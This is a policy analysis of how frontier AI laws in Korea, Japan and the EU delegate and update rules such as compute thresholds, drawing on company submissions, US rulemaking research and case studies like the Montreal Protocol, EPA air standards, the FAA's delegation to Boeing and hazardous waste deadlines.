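### Japan's working group and the companies it heard

Seven people sit on the Cabinet Office working group that is preparing Japan's revision. The chair, Shishido, is a law professor at the University of Tokyo. Ikegai and Okazaki are also professors, and Tonomura and Okada Jun are lawyers. The business members are Okada Yosuke, who runs the AI company ABEJA, and Naganuma, who leads an international strategy group at the business federation Keidanren, 日本時事新聞 reports. No member is listed as representing consumers, workers or a campaign group.

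Business has two of the group's seven seats, too few to control it but enough to make sure its concerns come up. Individual influence is hard to trace because the minutes of the first meeting do not identify speakers. Tonomura, Okada Jun and Ikegai asked as early as 2024 whether frontier models needed binding law, so the group's support for it is unsurprising.

On 11 November 2026 the group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office asked the companies how they saw the risks, what they were doing about them and which rules they thought necessary.

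Anthropic told the group that voluntary action by developers was not enough. It supported clear rules and government supervision, including risk reports every six months, but only for frontier developers. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every business, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its models' weights. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, was most concerned that companies in Japan would face burdens that foreign services would avoid.

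The table compares these requests with the draft outline that the group produced a week later, using 日本時事新聞's account of both.

| Company | Request | Draft outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding rules for frontier developers | Yes, for providers of high-performance AI |
| Anthropic | Risk reports every six months | Not included |
| Anthropic | One evaluation and one report that several countries accept | A general aim of matching foreign rules |
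| Google | No duties before a company offers its AI | No approval stage, but providers must have safeguards |
| Google | Incident reports only for serious harm that has occurred in Japan | Partly; officials could also demand information when harm is likely |
| Google | Safety standards for all businesses | No, only for high-performance services with some use in Japan |
| SB Intuitions | Protection for trade secrets | Yes |
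| SB Intuitions | Equal treatment of foreign services | Yes |

The matches make the companies look more influential than they were. Officials presented their own draft at the same meeting, so they must have chosen its four main elements before the companies spoke. Members had also raised the problem of foreign services on 28 October. The companies are more likely to have influenced the promises to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reporting, because neither was among those four elements, though both are fairly obvious things to promise.

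Each company's requests suited its own position. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so a duty to write them would add less work for it than for a competitor that doesn't. It also asked that its voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7, count towards any legal duty. Google's proposal would have extended standards to developers of open models that compete with its own. SB Intuitions would gain if its foreign rivals faced the same costs. These requests may still be good ideas, but officials should expect companies to recommend the rules they find easiest to follow.

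This comparison covers only three of the six companies at the hearing. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI, and it published NTT's in a format from which 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text. OpenAI's is the most important omission because it is one of the companies the government reportedly has in mind for the new duties. The draft outline also ruled out direct penalties, which is a major benefit to developers. None of the three companies whose requests are public is reported to have asked for this, and the public cannot tell whether one of the others did or officials thought of it themselves.

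The government held a more open consultation on its voluntary AI guideline in December 2025, although it lasted only seven days. The Cabinet Office received 377 comments, 308 of them from individuals. Some wanted to require technology that identifies AI-generated content, while others wanted to let businesses decide how to handle training data. One commenter welcomed new passages on the sources of training data and said they had asked for them earlier. Ordinary commenters may therefore have had some effect on the guideline, though companies are not legally required to follow it.

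### What American research has found

One decree and one draft outline cannot show whether business usually wins. American researchers can study many rules at once because federal agencies normally publish a proposal, the comments on it and a final version. The best-known study is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. For each rule, they compared whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with how the final rule differed from the proposal.

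Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to move towards the position of business commenters but not of other commenters, and that the effect grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. They mostly studied ordinary rules that attracted little public attention. A notice on how to count training computation fits that description fairly well, but a rule written soon after a major AI incident fits it less well.

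Marissa Golden's earlier *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) reached a different conclusion. It examined eleven rules at three agencies and found that businesses submitted many of the comments but did not have undue influence over the results. With so few rules, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

Later researchers studied lobbying outside the formal comments. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Before the environmental agency published its proposals, it had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined the White House's review of more than 1,500 regulations. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups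 lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Korea's formal consultation changed little, but this is less reassuring if, as the American evidence suggests, much of the influence comes earlier, while officials are still preparing a proposal. MSIT had settled on light regulation and a period without fines before it published anything. Comparing only the November draft with the final decree would therefore miss any lobbying that led to those decisions.

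The American studies cannot settle the Korean case either. They find correlations, which may arise because business comments persuade agencies with better technical information, or because agencies change rules for reasons that businesses happen to share. The Korean drafts also contain two changes that the industry disliked, on labelling and on incident deadlines, which a thoroughly captured ministry would not have made.

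### Information and influence

Ministries have good reasons to talk to the companies they regulate. Without such contact, Korean officials might not have realised that data centre operators would convert their buildings in stages. In its 2026 comments on the safety notice, BSA identified a flaw in how MSIT would divide responsibility between two companies that train the same model. A ministry that refused to meet developers would avoid some pressure, but it would write worse rules.

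Developers do not always ask for less regulation. Anthropic asked for binding rules in Japan, and the companies at the hearing disagreed about who should have duties and what they should report. Officials can use such disagreements to test one company's claims against another's. This works less well for trade secret protection and lighter paperwork, which all the companies want.

Officials need the facts that only companies know, and may have to keep some of them secret. They have much less reason to withhold companies' preferences about what the law should demand, such as their opinions on penalties. Japan could publish the policy parts of OpenAI's and Sakana AI's submissions and remove the technical details. Korea could publish a list of its meetings before each draft and a short explanation of every substantial change. Both could also pay independent experts to comment, since few civic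 groups can afford to hire someone who knows how to count training computation.

The final version of MSIT's safety notice will soon provide a clearer test of whether firms can weaken a frontier safety rule through a delegated power. If it relaxes the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents to California's usual 15 days, and the ministry gives no reason beyond the industry's objections, that will be strong evidence that firms can. Critics will not be able to cite the notice as an example if the 24-hour deadline stays.

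## Whether delegated powers in other technology laws loosened or tightened rules

The Korean and Japanese AI acts are too new to show whether officials tend to loosen or tighten delegated rules over the years, so this section compares four older technology laws. To be included, a law had to cover a technology whose dangers experts expected to understand better over time, let somebody change what firms must do without a new statute or treaty, and have a record of at least ten years. The laws also differ in what prompts a decision, which makes them useful to compare.

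None of these criteria refers to the outcome, but well-known cases are still more likely to come to mind. People know about the delegation of aircraft certification because two planes crashed. Three of the four cases are also American. The four cases can show how a particular clause helped or blocked a change, but not how often delegated powers loosen rules.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

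Member governments can change the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the governments that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists. Expert panels report at least every four years, and governments decide on adjustments after these reports. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can decide. An adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

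Governments used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, but the amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it.

The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by mid-1998. Adjustments then moved several deadlines earlier.

| Chemicals | Deadline for developed countries before | Year of adjustment | Deadline after |
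|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Halve by mid-1998 | 1990 | End by 2000 |
| CFCs | End by 2000 | 1992 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | End by 2000 | 1992 | End by 1994 |
| HCFCs | End by 2030 | 2007 | End by 2020, apart from a little for servicing equipment |

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings up to 2018. Not all of them made the treaty stricter. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* includes one on HCFCs that lets governments permit continued production for uses they agree are essential.

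Overall, the rules still clearly tightened, partly because the treaty scheduled cuts from the start that would take effect even if governments did nothing further. Large chemical companies had also developed substitutes they wanted to sell, so a faster phase-out benefited some of the firms it regulated. Frontier AI developers have no such reason to welcome a lower compute threshold. An adjustment to the treaty's schedule also needs broad agreement, so one government that changed its mind after an election could not undo the schedule alone.

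The procedure applied only to chemicals already in the treaty. Governments therefore had to amend the treaty to limit HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals and warm the climate. They agreed on the amendment in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022. Korea's Article 32 has a similar limit, because only parliament can replace its computation test.

### Air quality standards and their five-year reviews

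The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress ordered it to review each limit by 1980 and every five years after that. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes the steps of a review. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside experts checks their summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit only after that check. This separation is meant to keep political pressure out of the science.

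Particle pollution is the most important of the six. According to figures McCray and colleagues cite, controlling it accounts for roughly two thirds of the estimated benefits of all US regulation. The table shows how the limits changed, in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Year | What EPA did about particles |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Stopped measuring all airborne particles and limited those under 10 micrometres |
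| 1997 | Added an annual limit of 15 for particles under 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | Cut the daily limit for these fine particles from 65 to 35 |
| 2012 | Cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | Reviewed the annual limit and kept it at 12 |
| 2024 | Cut it to 9 |
| 2025 | Asked a federal court to strike down the limit of 9 |

The reviews let EPA change what it measured as well as the numerical limit. Early rules dealt with visible smoke, but later research found that the smallest particles did the most harm. Regulators will need the same freedom under an AI law if training computation becomes a poor guide to danger. McCray and colleagues also credit the reviews with creating demand for research, because scientists and funders knew that officials would soon need the results. Congress funded a ten-year research programme on particles to inform the coming reviews.

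EPA has often missed the five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several only after somebody sued. The limit for lead stayed at 1.5 micrograms from 1978 until 2008, when EPA cut it to 0.15 on a court-ordered timetable.

Presidents have also affected the results. EPA proposed a stricter ozone limit in 2010, but President Obama had it withdraw the plan in 2011, and the limit did not change until 2015. Decisions on fine particles since 2020 have closely followed changes of administration. McCray and colleagues found that reviews had relaxed some standards and tightened others.

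The limits still became stricter on the whole. Congress told EPA to set them at the level that protects public health with a margin of safety, and EPA may not weigh the cost to industry. Most new research found harm at lower concentrations, so officials who followed the law usually had to tighten the limits. A ministry required by law both to promote AI and to keep it safe has no similar instruction to put safety ahead of industry's costs.

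### The FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs are safe. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design itself, and since the 1950s Congress has let it delegate some of the checking to qualified private individuals. For decades the FAA appointed them one by one, although many worked for the manufacturer. In 2005 it created a system that let a company choose and manage its own team of checkers. Boeing joined that system in 2009.

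Boeing began work on the 737 MAX two years later. At first the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did delegated work.

The delegated work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials did not learn of the increase. The software also relied on a single sensor. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

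The airworthiness rules had not become laxer on paper, but the FAA had changed who checked that Boeing met them. It could do this one plan at a time, without publishing a new rule. The nearest equivalent in AI is a law that lets developers decide whether their own models are dangerous enough to regulate. A threshold could stay at 10^26 FLOP for years while officials checked fewer and fewer of the figures developers gave them.

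In a law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Congress told the FAA to delegate more fully to approved companies unless it found a reason not to. Boeing and other manufacturers wanted faster certification, and until the crashes delegation had done little visible harm. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, barring the FAA from delegating decisions on critical safety features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX planes, though it returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025.

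McCray and colleagues had counted air safety among their successes in 2010. They admired the separate National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and has issued more than 10,000 recommendations, over 80% of which the authorities have implemented. But such a board can learn only after an accident has happened. Even after the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, although the FAA's own analysis suggested that an unfixed fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Learning from accidents would be much worse for an AI system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

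### The hazardous waste "hammers"

By the time Congress passed the 1984 hazardous waste law, it no longer trusted EPA. In 1976 it had given the agency 18 months to write hazardous waste rules. *An Overview of RCRA*, by the EPA lawyer Hill (1991), recounts that the Carter administration gave the programme little money and EPA missed the deadline. Campaigners sued, and EPA issued the rules in stages between 1980 and 1982. By then the Reagan administration wanted to deregulate, and EPA delayed further rules while its senior officials were caught up in a scandal.

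Congress responded by setting EPA 72 new deadlines, 58 of them within two and a half years, according to Porter (1986), who ran EPA's waste programme. Some came with a "hammer", a strict rule that would take effect automatically if EPA failed to write its own.

The best example is the ban on putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1984) gave EPA 45 months to decide how companies should treat the first third of the listed wastes before disposal, 55 months for the second third and 66 months for the last. If EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could keep burying the waste in landfills that met certain standards, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative, but if it missed the last deadline, nobody could bury the remaining waste.

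The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (1990) reported in March that EPA had missed the first two deadlines and that the wastes still lacking treatment standards had moved to the final group. Only 121 wastes had standards by then, and standards for more than 415 were due in May. EPA issued the last set on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline, and expected it to cost companies $350 million to $440 million a year (EPA, 1990).

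The same law gave EPA six months to set standards for any waste it later classified as hazardous, but this time with no penalty for being late. EPA missed those deadlines, an environmental group sued, and the agency needed four further sets of rules between 1991 and 1998 to catch up, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

This is unusually good evidence that the penalty mattered, because the agency, the statute and the type of decision were the same. The comparison is imperfect because six months was a much shorter deadline than 66, and EPA might have missed it even with a penalty. But the mild penalty also failed when EPA had 45 or 55 months.

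The final hammer, a total ban, gave industry a reason to want EPA to finish its rules. A refinery that preferred weak rules would normally welcome delay, but under the ban, delay meant it could not bury its waste.

### What happened when nobody acted

| Case | Result if nobody made a decision | Direction over time |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The next scheduled cut took effect | Mostly tighter |
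| Air quality standards | The old limit stayed until somebody sued | Mostly tighter, but late and with reversals |
| FAA and Boeing | Boeing kept the work it already had | Looser until the crashes, then tighter |
| Hazardous waste, final deadline | Companies lost the right to bury the waste | Tighter, on time |

In these cases, delegation did not consistently loosen or tighten rules. The outcome depended a good deal on who benefited from delay. Rules arrived on time or early where inaction hurt the regulated firms, but arrived late or became weaker in practice where it suited them. Other factors also mattered, especially the availability of substitutes for CFCs and the strict health test for air pollution.

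### How often governments update old rules

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes of "planned adaptation", in which a government commits in advance to reconsider a rule and gathers new evidence to do so. They collected 32 reported efforts to review existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. More than half failed the first check, because the researchers could not confirm that the review had happened or had led to substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without new evidence, or studied rules without changing them.

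The five remaining programmes covered air pollutants, aviation safety, drug safety after approval, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In the air pollutant, aviation and drug programmes, the pressure for regular learning came from outside the agency. All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule.

The survey was informal, might have missed good programmes, and didn't count how many rules became stricter. But it suggests that having the power to update rules usually doesn't lead to updates, even when presidents of both parties have asked for them. That may be harmless for most rules, but leaving a compute threshold unchanged effectively loosens it, because training methods keep improving.

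Research on deadlines is more systematic. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) measured how often Congress sets deadlines for American agencies and what difference they make, in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. About 8% of the rules had a deadline. These rules were finished about 100 days sooner on average than the others, but an average of 386 days late, according to Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*. Important rules were 508 days late. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, a revision to a frontier threshold that came 386 days late would be out of date by a factor of nearly seven.

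Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found more than 4,320 deadlines between 1995 and 2014. Agencies met about half of the deadlines that had usable records. They met nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts, probably because a judge was monitoring compliance and could order further steps.

Deadlines also seem to work best when officials already want to act. *A Race for the Regs* found that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress sets more deadlines and agencies finish rules faster, especially rules with deadlines. A deadline alone would therefore probably do little to make a hostile future minister issue rules.

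### Duties and deadlines

A duty to act replaces "the minister may" with "the minister must". The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that American courts can order an agency to do what the law requires, but not what it only permits. Vague duties are nearly as weak as permissions. One law required agencies to keep reviewing their environmental procedures and revise them "as necessary", and a court refused to force the Interior Department to finish a review that had begun more than six years earlier.

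The duty therefore has to name a specific decision and a date, and somebody must be able to sue if the date is missed. Atherley notes that courts usually refuse to hear suits by members of Congress. A missed AI deadline also may not harm any identifiable person until an accident happens. An AI statute could solve this by naming who may sue, such as a human rights commission. Courts can order an official to make a decision but can't dictate what it is, so a reluctant minister who loses the case can still choose the weakest permitted rule.

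Tight deadlines also cause problems. Agencies take staff from other work to meet them, and Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to take effect before the usual public consultation. Wu proposes lighter court review for agencies that finish on time. That could help an overworked ministry, but Wu accepts that it suits cases where the legislature and the agency want the same thing.

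### Defaults

A default sets what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Its main advantage over a bare duty is that it needs no lawsuit. The legislature can write a strict rule itself, as Congress did for waste, or it can let the agency's proposed rules take effect. A 1990 law on food labels made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules binding if the agency had no final rules after 24 months. Congress has also withheld part of an agency's budget until the agency issued a rule.

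The first two waste deadlines show that a mild default may change little. If a default is very harsh, firms may not prepare for it because they expect parliament to cancel it at the last minute. One case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that these defaults, known as hammers, made an agency act quickly but also led it to neglect other duties, pass decisions to junior staff and leave scientific questions unresolved.

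Legislators also have to know enough to write a sensible default. According to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, the 1984 act reads in many places more like agency regulations than a statute. Parliament would find it hard to write a default for AI safety tests, which change quickly, but fairly easy to write one for a compute threshold, where the default can be a single number.

### Bans on weakening, expert triggers and sunsets

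A ban on weakening lets officials tighten a rule but not loosen it. The 1984 act listed the concentrations of toxic chemicals above which the disposal ban applied. It told EPA to substitute stricter levels when necessary but gave it no power to relax them. American energy law similarly bars officials from weakening efficiency standards for appliances. In 2004 that ban stopped the Bush administration from replacing an air conditioner standard with a weaker one.

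Officials can get around such a ban by changing how they measure compliance or by granting exemptions. The ban may also make them more reluctant to tighten rules. A minister who suspects that 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold, but cannot raise it again if it proves too low, may lower it only to 5 × 10^25.

With an expert trigger, a finding by specialists starts the process of changing a rule. This worked well with the Montreal Protocol's panels, partly because governments had agreed in advance to base their decisions on the panels' reports. The weak point is that the findings can depend on who picks the experts. In 2018 EPA disbanded a panel of specialists on particle pollution that had been advising its outside committee, and in 2020 it kept the existing pollution limit. A minister can also ignore the experts' report, since they only advise.

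A sunset is a date on which a law, power or exemption expires unless somebody renews it. Delay in renewing a safety duty that is due to expire, as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would, helps the duty's opponents, while delay in renewing an exemption favours safety. The 1984 act let EPA postpone a disposal ban for up to two years where the country lacked treatment capacity, with short extensions for individual companies that had contracted to build it, so firms could not turn a temporary shortage into a permanent exemption. For frontier AI, sunsets are more useful on safe harbours and waivers than on the main duties.

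### A threshold clause for frontier models

A legislature could apply these lessons by combining a duty with a deadline, a default and a ban on weakening the rules. In plain words, the clause might read as follows.

1. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training computation.
2. By 31 January each year, the minister must publish a review of the threshold and set the figure that will apply from 1 March.
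3. If the minister sets no figure by 31 January, the threshold falls on 1 March to one third of its current level.
4. Without a vote in parliament, the minister may not set a figure higher than the one in paragraph 3. The same applies to any new condition or counting method that would exempt a model.

The cut to one third is smaller than the estimated sixfold improvement because an automatic rule should leave room for error. A minister who thinks progress is faster can make a deeper cut without a vote.

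Now suppose the minister would like to leave frontier developers alone.

| What the minister does | Result on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Publishes a review and keeps 10^26 | Invalid, so the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Makes a token cut to 9.9 × 10^25 | Invalid, with the same result |
| Stops counting fine-tuning | The old counting method still applies |
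| Asks parliament to keep 10^26 | The threshold stays if parliament agrees |
| Accepts the lower threshold but never checks developers | Models above 3.3 × 10^25 have duties that nobody enforces |

Under a purely discretionary power such as Korea's, the threshold would stay at 10^26 FLOP if no one acted. Here, a developer with a model trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties within a year unless parliament voted otherwise. Industry would lobby parliament, but would have to argue publicly for a specific number.

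The clause could lower the threshold too far. After four years without a decision, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which many more firms could afford to reach. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a model trained with that much compute would match one trained with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP today, so the threshold would still be too high. If methods improved only twofold a year, the model would match one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today, and the law would cover models that few people now consider dangerous. Parliament would then have to raise the threshold. An independent safety institute could approve the increase more quickly, but a minister who wanted weak rules could try to influence who runs the institute.

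Enforcement is a bigger gap. The FAA's experience suggests that a reluctant minister would accept the lower number and let developers check themselves. The clause also has no effect if the detailed duties are unfinished, which was Korea's problem in 2026. A default like the one for food labels could help. If Korea's act had made the latest draft of the safety notice binding a year after the act took effect, the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents would apply from 22 January 2027 unless the ministry had issued something else. A minister might publish a weaker draft before that date, so the act would also need to set minimum contents for the notice.

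## How the EU AI Act updates its own rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, already contains weaker versions of some of these clauses. It is much more detailed than a framework statute. Its 113 articles set out what companies must do, when most duties begin and the compute threshold for the most capable models. But lawmakers expected parts of the Act to go out of date, so they gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, several procedures for updating it. If those procedures work, a legislature can write detailed AI rules and still keep them current.

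### Changing the compute threshold

The act's strictest duties for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The European Commission's *Article 52*, part of an online guide to the act, sets out the procedure.

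The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, the EU's version of a delegated rule. It must first consult experts from each member state, according to *Article 97*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, kept these limits.

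Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting, but neither can rewrite the Commission's text. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither institution objects, the new threshold takes effect. They still have more control than Korea's National Assembly has over a decree. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, so a majority in one institution could keep the threshold at its current figure.

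Unlike Korea's Article 32, Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. But it sets no deadline for doing so, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The threshold could also move in either direction. Article 51 gives two examples of reasons to change it: better algorithms, which favour a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which favours a higher one. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that updates would ensure the threshold continued to single out "the most advanced models".

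If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10^23 by early December 2026. To keep covering that capability, the Commission would have had to cut the threshold by a factor of about 65. To cover only the few leading models, it might instead raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. It could defend either change under Article 51, though its stated aim fits an increase better. That is worrying for safety, because a higher threshold could exclude models that are no longer among the leaders but are still as dangerous as before.

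The Commission had made neither change by late July. Its *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25, and Japan's working group was still using that figure for comparison in the autumn.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate an individual model that took less computation to train, if its capabilities or impact match those of the models Article 51 is meant to cover. Korea's government has no equivalent power. The Commission considers criteria listed in an annex to the act, such as the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. Parliament or the Council can block a change to the criteria, but neither votes on individual models. A developer can challenge a designation in court or, after six months, ask the Commission to reconsider it by giving new reasons.

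A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. A majority of its members must agree, under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel also advises on how to classify models and helps develop tests, according to the European Commission's (2025) call for members.

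*Article 90* of the act says the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter after an alert. *Recital 163*, in the preamble, goes further and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 does not require the Commission to answer the panel or publish the alert. The Commission could therefore drop the matter to avoid a dispute with a developer, and the public might never know.

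It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts or whether the Commission has designated any model in this way. The act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should become public. Korea's ministry has not published a similar list of models that meet its three-part test.

Designation makes the law less predictable. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the EU has turned systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving the uncertainty about these models. This criticism is fair from the perspective of a developer whose model falls just below 10^25 FLOP. But much of the uncertainty is about the models themselves, and a clear numerical threshold would hide that uncertainty without resolving it.

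### The code of practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, but the act gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice under Article 56 supplies much of the method. The European Commission promises signatories simpler compliance and will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

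Article 56 favours developers over other participants. The AI Office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other businesses "may support the process", according to the copy of the act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In practice, many outsiders took part. The AI Office chose chairs with no financial interest in the industry, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three rounds of feedback and hundreds of participants. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline.

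Members of Parliament who had helped write the act pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken it, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports. One of them, Brando Benifei of Italy, said model providers had "obtained important concessions". He also thought legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

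This is weaker evidence of industry influence than Korea's data centre decree, where officials changed specific figures after operators objected. Benifei wanted a strong code and did not say which concessions companies had won. But the companies clearly had leverage over the drafters, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. Meta still refused in July 2025. Companies cannot opt out of a Korean decree, an advantage of binding delegated rules that their critics tend to overlook.

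The original act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the earlier text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Lawmakers removed that power in July 2026 because codes have limited legal effect and, in their view, did not need formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules if it judges a code inadequate, but when a large developer refuses to sign a good code, the Commission can no longer threaten to give that code wider force.

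Officials can also clarify a code without rewriting it. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It has a checklist for dividing up four responsibilities, including oversight and independent assurance. The study could help companies that want to follow the code, but it does not add duties for those that don't.

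### Regular reviews

Article 112 of the act requires the European Commission to review the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, every year. It does not require a yearly review of the compute threshold. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and report on the whole act by August 2029. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 7,800 between the act's entry into force and that report.

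The European Commission published its first yearly report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. Officials examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, so the newest evidence was almost a year old. Most governments in the consultation saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because nobody was enforcing it yet. One government suggested banning AI intended to develop malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws covered the risk well enough but promised to keep monitoring it.

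The report identified a gap in the bans, which did not cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission can add high-risk uses by delegated act, but only new legislation can add a ban. Parliament and the Council passed a ban in July, but their negotiators had agreed on one by the end of May, so the report was probably not the main reason for it.

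The table compares these procedures with ordinary legislation.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who can block it | Minimum time | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute threshold (Article 51) | Commission | Parliament or Council (Article 97) | Three months after notification, unless both agree sooner | No change by 27 July 2026 |
| Designation of a model | Commission, with or without an alert | Nobody in advance; the developer can go to court | None set | Unclear |
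| Scientific panel alert (Article 90) | Majority of the panel | Commission can decline to act on it | None set | Unclear |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | AI Office | Any developer can refuse to sign | None set | Yes, in 2025 |
| Yearly review of bans and high-risk uses (Article 112) | Commission, which must do it | Nobody, but the review changes no rules itself | Due once a year | First report in May 2026 |
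| New legislation | Commission | Parliament or Council | None set; the omnibus took under eight months | Yes, in 2026 |

### A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and releases it in Europe. Outside researchers then find that it can help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. This is plausible because, if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the model could match one that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

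The presumption in Article 51 does not apply to the model. The company must still notify the Commission if technical tests show that the model has "high impact capabilities", however much computation was used to train it. The company would probably run those tests itself, and notifying would bring it new duties. It might conclude, on good grounds or out of self-interest, that a model this small does not qualify.

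The researchers could take their evidence to the scientific panel. If a majority of the panel agreed, the panel could alert the Commission, which could then ask the company for documents and evaluate the model. The Commission could also do this without an alert. If it then designated the model as posing systemic risk, the company would have the same duties as the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could order the company to reduce the risk or restrict access to the model.

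Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^24 would be a slower way to cover this model. The change would normally take effect at least three months after the Commission adopted it, and it would also cover every other model above the new threshold. Lowering the threshold would make more sense if the Commission expected many similar models, because developers would know before training that their models were covered.

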